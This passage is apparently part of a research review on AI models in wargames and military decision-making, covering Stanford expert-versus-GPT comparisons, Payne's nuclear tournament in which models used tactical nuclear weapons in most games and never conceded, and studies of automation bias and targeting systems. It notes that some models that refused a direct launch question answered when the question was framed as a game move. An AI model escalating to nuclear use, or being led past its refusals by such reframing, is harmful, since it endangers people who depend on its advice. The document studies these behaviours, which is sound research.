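The result for accuracy is surprising, because precision was the second-largest influence on trust in Lushenko's survey of senior officers. The numbers in the briefing may explain it. Over 300 tense encounters, a system with 70–85% accuracy would misjudge 45 to 90, and one with 95–99% accuracy would misjudge 3 to 15, so a team that wanted to avoid even one mistaken shooting had reason to distrust both. The researchers could also have missed a real effect. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, they could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in the share of teams giving an order.

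Of the teams that were aggressive in the first move, 94% were also aggressive in the second, compared with 65% of those that began with restraint. The researchers defined "aggressive" broadly, though. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory, while gathering foreign intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" counted as aggressive. A team that opened talks with Beijing, watched Chinese forces and tried to deter an attack would therefore have counted as aggressive on balance. Lamparth and colleagues accept that the labels are subjective and use them only to compare people with models.

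The experts had little choice about the misfire, because the president overruled anyone who wanted a person to approve each shot. In a later version, played in autumn 2025, the players took China's side and made a recommendation about a similar system with 95% accuracy. Keating (2026), a Vox journalist who took part, reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that every group insisted on human approval, even as the crisis worsened. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. These players acted as the officers in Lushenko's survey said they would prefer to, but this was a single session of American staffers and China specialists.

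### Simulating the experts

The comparison used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 that are much weaker than today's. A single model simulated a whole team. It received the briefing, descriptions of six players' backgrounds, and an instruction to imitate human behaviour as accurately as possible. For each move, it wrote about 1,050 words of discussion, followed by the team's choices. Each model simulated ten teams in each of the eight combinations of conditions, for a total of 80 games per model.

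| Players | Options (of 21) chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive first move | Aggressive in move two after a restrained first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

Three models were compared with the experts on three varied conditions, and in only one of the nine comparisons did a model react differently. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the crew's training. This was an easy test because two of the three human results were null results from a small sample, and the third was predictable, since a team is likely to respond differently to a China preparing to take Taiwan than to one that has withdrawn its boats.

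The comparison of individual options was also lenient, because an option counted as a match if the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing 48 expert teams with 80 simulated ones gives a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points, so an option chosen by 50% of the expert teams and 65% of the simulated ones could count as a match. Even so, GPT-4o, the newest and most capable of the three models, matched the experts on the fewest options.

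In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI system choose targets while a person fired. In the second move, all three models chose to increase weapons production at home more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 called up civilian reserves or started a draft far more often than the other two models, and GPT-4o tended to choose secret operations.

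The Stanford study found mixed results on whether models were more aggressive than experts, although *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises it as showing that they were significantly more aggressive. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated a team's choices without first writing a discussion, they were less aggressive than the experts. Writing the discussion brought them closer to the human level and took GPT-4o past it. It also made all three models choose more options in total than people did. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less warlike than the experts by changing how much it wrote before it answered.

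The models also reacted differently to orders. When the briefing included the president's three priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese boats about 17 percentage points more often than when the briefing omitted them, although the third priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they chose to hold fire less often.

The simulated discussions were the least convincing part. Each invented official typically spoke once, named an option and agreed with the others, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Only the accuracy of the AI weapon led to any real debate. Instructions to discuss and disagree did not help. The teams' choices did not differ significantly even when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

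This is a serious failing in a substitute for human players, because much of what a wargame shows comes from disagreement. A simulation in which everyone agrees would have no equivalent of the officer in Lin-Greenberg's games who resisted an immediate strike. But GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's, and Lamparth and colleagues expect more capable models to improve further.

The Taiwan game in which a human council was bolder than an AI one suggests that such comparisons are unstable. George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted the game from the Stanford scenario and used GPT-4 as the AI council. The human council threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and sent escorted ships through the Taiwan Strait. Americans played China, and the organisers did not fully separate them from the human council's discussions. The format may also explain why the humans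 were the more aggressive side this time. The Stanford teams ticked options on a list, and most of the options in the second move counted as aggressive, whereas the George Mason teams could recommend whatever they liked.

### Nuclear crises without people

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

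Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more forceful one and told only the side whose action had changed.

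In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 16 (76%), at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which targets a rival's homeland. The only game without nuclear use was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

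GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, but concedes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

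The 95% figure is the share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons even once, so it doesn't mean the models used them almost all the time. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of being nuclear, about 95% of games (1 − 0.91³¹) would include nuclear use.

Results from single questions look much milder. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose a course of action. In escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers. At that rate, about 45% of Payne's games would have included nuclear use.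 Part of the contrast therefore comes from counting by game rather than by answer, and the rest may come from differences in the models and the rules of the game.

No people played Payne's game, so there is no human result to compare with the models'. Officials might also have crossed the nuclear threshold, since the format pushes players towards force. A defeat at the deadline was final, no player had to live in the country afterwards, and some instructions told a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne presents the tournament as a study of how models reason, and says that simulations need calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning before anyone uses them to study strategy.

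### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point to the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

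Payne suspects that training on people's ratings of its answers made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame that restraint. Panda and Reddie describe this as an explanation of escalation, but Payne offers it mainly as an explanation of restraint. The earlier game on which Elbaum and Panter (2025) based theirs gives Payne's explanation some support, because the one model without such training escalated more than the others.

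A third possibility is that the rules of the game cause the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They held some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, without demonstrations. When Red had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

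League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because Payne's players chose from a menu and did not set their own goals. They propose using one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and varying both features separately:

| | Players choose from a menu | Players make any move |
|---|---|---|
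| The game assigns a goal | 100 runs | 100 runs |
| Players set their own goals | 100 runs | 100 runs |

The figure of 100 runs per cell is illustrative and fits their estimate of a few hundred in total. With that many, researchers could reliably detect a change of about 14 percentage points in the share of games with nuclear use, whether the menu or the goal caused it. If neither mattered, the model and its training would be likelier causes of nuclear use.

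Small changes to a model's settings can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran each version of the game ten times. They first changed the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's text is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33.

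They then left the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. Asking for thoughts about balancing goals and risks cut it by 28%, and adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8%. No nuclear attacks occurred with the de-escalation instruction, but they were already rare without it, averaging 0.08 per country per game, or about six attacks in ten games.

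Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict models in national security work are premature, since users without technical training can control escalation. But they tested only one model, chosen because its limited safety training made it a hard case. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version they tracked. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in would have scored well.

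This finding makes it harder to justify using models in place of officials. If a sentence or a setting can halve the amount of escalation, researchers need data from people to decide which version resembles a real cabinet. Human answers also change with wording, but people have no temperature setting, and nobody knows which value would correspond to a tired official.

Other details that should not matter can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports the choices of nine models in a game where only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game. The models were given the same history of earlier moves in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch,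 but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Their answers may therefore reflect how models play games more than what they would advise a government.

### What simulated players can add

The best argument for using models is practical. League and Dawson point out that researchers can run hundreds of games in hours, instead of dozens over months, and record all the players' written reasoning. They can also change one sentence and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with people who have already played once. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* warns that refusing to use models as an analytic tool would mean relying on narrower evidence and smaller samples on questions where mistakes are catastrophic.

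But more runs reduce only random error. If 40% of officials would order a strike in some crisis and a model does so 60% of the time, 100 runs will give an estimate of about 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the margin falls to about 1 point, but the estimate is still about 20 points too high. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, and models trained on much the same books on nuclear strategy may share a bias.

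A model with the wrong average could still be useful if its answers shifted as people's do. For example, learning about a rival's AI might raise the share of officials who strike from 40% to 50%, and the share of model-simulated officials who strike from 60% to 70%. The model would overstate how often officials strike but correctly estimate the effect of the information, which is what an experiment usually measures. The Stanford study tested this for only three conditions, one of which changed the experts' choices. To trust the method, researchers would need to test it against many experiments with known human results, including some surprising ones, and keep those results out of the model's training data.

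Researchers might instead combine a few experts with many simulated players. A model would predict each real team's choice from its members' backgrounds, and researchers would use the predictions to reduce the random variation between teams. If the predictions and the real choices have a correlation of r, this is equivalent to multiplying the number of teams by 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample, while a correlation of zero would add nothing. The models of 2023–24 made much the same choices for pacifists and sociopaths, so their correlation would probably have been close to zero. Newer models may do better, and researchers could check this with the Stanford records.

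Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the behaviour of AI players deserves study as well. They disagree mostly about which question the games should answer. A game between models can help a government decide whether to buy a model as an adviser, but it can't show what ministers would do with the model's advice.

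Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that models lack the personal side of a human player. They bring no grudges against other participants, and they draw on far more information than any official remembers. Researchers could tell a model to forget things or to dislike someone, but they would have to know how much real officials forget and how grudges affect them, which is part of what researchers want to learn from the game.

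Models are more clearly useful for preparing games that people will play. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, look for contradictions and prepare answers to questions that players might ask. A cheap trial run with models could also reveal that one option is so attractive that nearly every simulated team picks it, and the designers could revise the options before inviting any experts. A trial run can expose flaws in the wording, but it can't show that the wording works, because people may misread things that a model doesn't. Models may struggle to run a game themselves. In a trial by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, described in *From Strategy to Code*, a game played entirely by AI had a coherent story but critical procedural errors.

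The remaining use for a language model is to advise human players. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the human team had not considered, and the players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted some of its ideas. But when Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. Two teams in the same condition could therefore receive opposite advice from a live model, and researchers would not know whether the teams differed because of their members or because of the advice. Writing the advice in advance would solve this, but players could not then ask for an explanation, as the experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop wanted to do.

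## How far the results hold for real crises

The cadets and citizens who take part in these experiments, like language models, stand in for the people who would decide in a real crisis, and an invented confrontation stands in for a real one. This is a weakness in external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings, tasks and times other than those studied.

Part of a result can carry over to a real crisis even if the rest does not. In the strait example, 40% of respondents chose a strike after an AI's report and 34% after an analysts' report. The 40% is a level, which depends on everything about the story and the people who read it. The 6-point gap is an effect, which is more likely to carry over because whatever makes volunteers more warlike than ministers should raise both shares. Researchers mostly hope that their effects carry over, so an objection has to give a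 reason to doubt the effects.

### Cadets, officials and heads of government

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, gathered 26 studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on an elite of politicians, civil servants or officers. He compared 162 treatment effects and found a significant difference between elite and public in 39 of them (24%). About eight of the 162 would look significant by chance even if the two groups always reacted alike. After a correction for this, 19 (12%) remained significant.

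Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They dropped 23 comparisons that they did not consider real political treatments and merged near-duplicates, which left 90. The share with a significant difference after correction rose to 23%. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elite. If a change in wording affects neither group, the two groups appear to agree. They differed in 43% of the 28 treatments that affected the public and in 63% of the 30 that affected the elite.

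These higher figures probably exaggerate the gap. Selecting effects that were significant in one group favours those that chance enlarged there, which makes the two groups look more different than they are. Guntermann and Lenz themselves think the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. Small elite samples add to the uncertainty. If 100 officials and 1,000 citizens are each split between two versions of a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' reactions is about 21 percentage points.

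In the aircraft test, cadets and young civilians seem to agree that it makes little difference whether the adviser is an AI or a human, but the results would look the same if few people in either group noticed the label. Guntermann and Lenz found only 13 effects for which researchers had reported checking whether the treatment registered with participants. The two groups differed only on the adviser's stated level of testing, which was also the only treatment that clearly affected the cadets.

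Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 members of the American elite and 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences. A high correlation means that the two groups rank policies similarly, but one group's support could still be 20 points lower for every policy. This suggests that much of the difference between elites and the public comes from demographics rather than the effects of holding office.

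Weighting answers by age and education helps with surveys of the public, which include many older graduates whose answers can count for more. It helps less with cadets. The West Point participants were 21 to 26 years old, so no weighting can show how a 60-year-old prime minister would answer. Age and education also don't cover everything that brings a person to power. The closest any of these experiments came to heads of government was the 117 British MPs who read about an automated nuclear threat, and most MPs never become prime minister.

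Whether it matters that participants are cadets depends on the task. Junior personnel identify aircraft, so cadets who will be lieutenants within a few years are reasonable participants for testing this. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces, whose age and experience could make them more or less prone to error. But cadets' choices are poor evidence about decisions to retaliate against a nuclear power, because lieutenants do not make those decisions.

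The gap in nationality is wider. The officers, officials and legislators in these experiments came from the United States, Israel, Australia, Britain and a few other European countries. Chinese and Russian citizens have answered polls and taken the aircraft test, but no Chinese or Russian officers or officials took part, and Americans played China in the games about Taiwan. The outcome of a bargaining crisis depends on both sides, so the experiments cover at most half of the people whose reactions to AI would matter.

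### Advisers and orders

Heads of government usually decide with advisers, who might catch one another's mistakes. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues tested whether groups are less prone than individuals to three biases that push people towards conflict. People take bigger risks when they are losing, read a harmful act as deliberate, and value a proposal less because the other side made it. In three large online experiments, groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. It made no significant difference whether the group had a hierarchy or decided as equals. Diverse groups were as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer adds that risk-taking under loss may increase when people decide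 together.

The tendency to see harm as deliberate is directly relevant to accidents with a rival's AI. If the finding carries over to cabinets, a president who consults advisers is as likely as a president alone to mistake a malfunction for an attack. But the participants were not officials, and strangers who meet online for one task lack the shared history and rivalries of a real cabinet.

None of the three biases involves advice from a machine, and simple arithmetic suggests that a group could follow such advice either more or less often than its members would alone. In the first robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people gave way to the robot in 62% of disputed decisions to fire. If five such people voted independently, a majority would give way 72% of the time. If each member followed wrong advice only 8% of the time, roughly the cadets' rate, a majority would do so less than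 1% of the time. Independent votes exaggerate whatever the members already tend to do. Real advisers read the same screen and listen to whoever speaks first, which brings the group's rate closer to that of its members. The aircraft test, the robot experiments and the Israeli targeting experiments all put one person in front of the screen, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

It also matters who the advisers are. Kertzer (2022), presenting research on 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, argues that advisers' readiness to use force shapes what states do, through what the advisers say in deliberations. Elizabeth Saunders's *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) warns that seasoned advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced leader. In a real crisis, such advisers would argue over an AI's report. A hawkish adviser could cite it and a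 cautious one attack it, and an inexperienced leader would struggle to tell which of them understood the system. A respondent who reads one report alone, with nobody contesting it, does not have to make that judgement.

Organisations can also rely too much on AI even when their members are unbiased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures. They believe something like this explains Israel's use of the Lavender system. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target commanders chose to require.

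Suppose commanders allow strikes on anyone a system rates as at least 80% likely to be a militant, and the ratings are accurate. Of 500 people rated at exactly 80%, 100 are not militants, and officers who follow the rule correctly will approve strikes on all 500. A study of those officers would find no automation bias. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias, but that training would not prevent the strikes on those 100 people.

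Kahn and colleagues think researchers could study the effect of orders in laboratory experiments with teams. Some teams could be ordered to act on the system's output unless they find evidence against it, and others to confirm every output with a separate source. Both groups would then face the same wrong recommendations. If the gap between them were much larger than the 10 points that separated cadets from young civilians in the aircraft test, armed forces would gain more from rewriting their procedures than from changing their training courses.

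### Games without casualties

The participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend wargames for studying rare events because of what they call ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they do in the world. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, lists their four reasons for preferring games to surveys in this respect: games immerse the players, the players often resemble real decision-makers, they interact with one another, and they face the consequences of their own choices.

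Few of the games about AI have all four advantages. The CSIS game and the Stanford game about Taiwan both had experienced players who argued with one another, but the key events happened regardless of what the players chose. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues accept that researchers must often trade realism for a clean comparison, and advise them to choose based on their research question.

Tecott's main objection is that games, though more realistic than surveys, may still not be realistic enough. When the stakes in the story are ruined cities and millions of deaths, players may not think as ministers would under that strain. She also doubts how far findings about one path to war apply to another, and how well anyone can play an adversary. Another concern is that umpires decide under time pressure what happens when two forces meet, often without explaining how, and may steer the game towards what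 they want to teach. An instructor who wants officers to leave with a healthy fear of nuclear escalation might design a very different game from a researcher who wants to know how likely escalation is.

Participants in these experiments face no real stakes, and nobody knows which way that biases the results. Real danger might make leaders more careful than players, or it might lead them to see the attack they expect, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. Blame also works differently in a real crisis. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action with the same outcome. A minister who wrongly overrules a warning system may expect to answer for it alone, while one who follows it can blame the machine. Questionnaire respondents face no inquiry afterwards, so their answers may understate how attractive the machine's advice is to someone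 with a career to protect.

An effect that is valid in an experiment can still be smaller in a real crisis. Suppose that an AI's authorship multiplies the odds of a strike (the chance of striking divided by the chance of not striking) by the same factor everywhere. In the strait example, moving from 34% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If real governments in that position would strike only 2% of the time after an analysts' report, the same factor gives 2.6% after an AI's report. The effect falls from 6 percentage points to 0.6, although strikes would still be almost a third more frequent. Experiments are therefore a safer guide to the direction of an effect in real crises than to its size.

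Researchers can sometimes compare a wargame with real events. Russia's different reactions to losing a drone and a crewed jet to Turkey in 2015 match the choices of the teams in Lin-Greenberg's drone wargame. The match is encouraging, but it is only one pair of incidents, and Russia had other reasons to act in Syria. Researchers can also base an experiment on a current crisis instead of an invented one. Peez did so with 253 US executive staffers, who answered questions about the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The staffers did not have to imagine the war, but their answers had no military consequences.

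Lin-Greenberg and colleagues suggest using games to explain why people act as they do, not to predict what they will do. Tecott finds this too modest, arguing that a game that identifies a cause of some behaviour should also improve forecasts of it, at least probabilistic ones, if researchers design the game well and run it many times. Most games about AI do not meet that condition, so for now they are more useful for learning why players make their choices than how often they make each choice.

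### An "algorithm" in 2022 and Maven in 2026

Most participants only read a phrase or a few lines describing the AI, and could not ask it questions. Armed forces now use software that can combine many sources and produce a fluent assessment.

Horowitz argues that trust in a technology tends to go through stages. Early on, during the hype, people think a system is better than it is and stop looking for its errors. As the system improves, they can come to trust it less than they should. For example, an analyst might be right 88% of the time. In the first year, a system is right 70% of the time, but the analyst believes it is right 90% of the time and wrongly defers to it. Five years later, the system is right 95% of the time, but the analyst remembers its failures, believes it is right only 85% of the time, and wrongly overrules it. An experiment in the first year would find automation bias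 and one in the sixth would find algorithm aversion, and both could be accurate.

Improvement may also make each error harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The advisers in the aircraft test were right only half the time. A deployed system should do far better, so its users would see long runs of correct output and have less reason to check. Invented figures show what this could mean for the number of mistakes:

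| Accuracy of the system | Recommendations | Wrong ones | Share of wrong ones that officers follow | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 500 | 60% | 300 |

The officers with the better system follow a much larger share of its wrong advice, but they still make fewer mistakes until the system gives them ten times as many recommendations to approve. The harm also depends on how often the system is wrong and how many recommendations it makes, so an experiment that measures only the share of wrong advice people follow is not enough to estimate it.

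The war against Iran made volume a real concern. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that American forces were relying on AI to speed up their operations. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the report, say decision-support software was key to the United States' ability to attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Before the war, the army's 18th Airborne Corps had used the Maven Smart System to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

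A headquarters that struck 1,000 targets in a day would have to approve one every 86 seconds, around the clock. Each West Point cadet received AI advice four or five times, in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Holbrook's participants and the Australian cadets made 12 decisions each. No participant in these experiments worked a night shift, inherited a backlog or spent two weeks learning that the system was usually right. The account of Maven doesn't show how such conditions affect judgment either, because it gives no figures for how many recommendations officers rejected, how long they looked at each one, or how many were wrong.

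Experiments that vary the label on a report measure what people currently associate with AI, and those associations will change. Findings should hold for longer when an experiment varies how often an adviser is right and lets people find out, because how people respond to evidence about accuracy depends less on the year. Researchers could also track changes over time directly by giving the aircraft test to a new sample every year, which would show whether cadets in 2025 did better than civilians in 2022 partly because three years had passed.

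### Logs, exercises and investigations

The most direct evidence would come from people using real systems at work. Targeting software can record what it recommended, when, and what the user did next. Researchers could use these logs to see how often officers rejected recommendations, how long they took, and whether they opened the underlying images. These figures alone would not show whether officers judged well, because the logs don't record which recommendations were right. Approving 95% of recommendations would be reasonable if 95% were right, but would suggest blind deference if half were wrong. Changes in these figures would be more informative than averages. If approvals rose and checking times fell on busy days, while the quality of the intelligence stayed the same, officers were probably checking less carefully.

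Exercises can supply the missing ground truth because the organisers know what is really there. They could add false recommendations to the feed and count how many the staff caught after one hour and after ten. They could also randomly assign headquarters to work with or without the software. The same people could take a short test beforehand, such as the aircraft task, which would show whether those who followed wrong advice on a questionnaire also followed it in the exercise. With 236 people, researchers could reliably detect a correlation between the two as low as about 0.18. The main weakness is that staff in an exercise expect tricks, so they may check recommendations more than they would in a war.

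After an accident, investigators can combine the system's records with testimony. Without the ship's tapes, which showed the airliner climbing, the Vincennes inquiry could not have established that the crew had misreported its altitude. But investigations start from disasters, which are a biased sample of decisions. Suppose 100 of a system's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and officers follow 20 of those. Investigators will study 20 accidents and find an officer who trusted the machine in every one, although officers caught four errors out of five. To see how officers usually respond to the system, investigators would also need the 80 near misses, which nobody has to report, and the cases in which someone rejected a correct warning and nothing happened.

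Armed forces have strong reasons to keep all of this secret. Logs could reveal sources, targets and the kinds of error that staff tend to miss, which an enemy could exploit. They could also be used as evidence against the officers who approved unlawful strikes or the commanders who set the rules. The companies that build the software have reason to hide how often it fails. The IDF has not said how often its analysts reject Habsora's suggestions, and outsiders can generally expect similar secrecy.

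Partial access is more realistic. Some researchers in this field already work inside military institutions. Laura Resnick Samotin, one of Kahn's co-authors, is at West Point, and Tecott wrote her review at the US Naval War College. Researchers with security clearances could analyse logs where they are stored and publish only summary figures, such as the share of recommendations that officers rejected and the median time they spent on each. These two figures would reveal little about any target. Governments could also commit in advance to a release schedule, so that they could not publish only the flattering months. Tecott notes a similar problem with old wargames, whose surviving records depend on what people chose to write down and declassify.

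Records of top leaders' decisions will take the longest to become available. The deliberations between presidents and advisers that Kertzer presented in 2022 end in 1988. If governments keep the questions that officials now ask AI systems and release them after a similar delay, historians will be able to read the questions from 2026 in about 2060.
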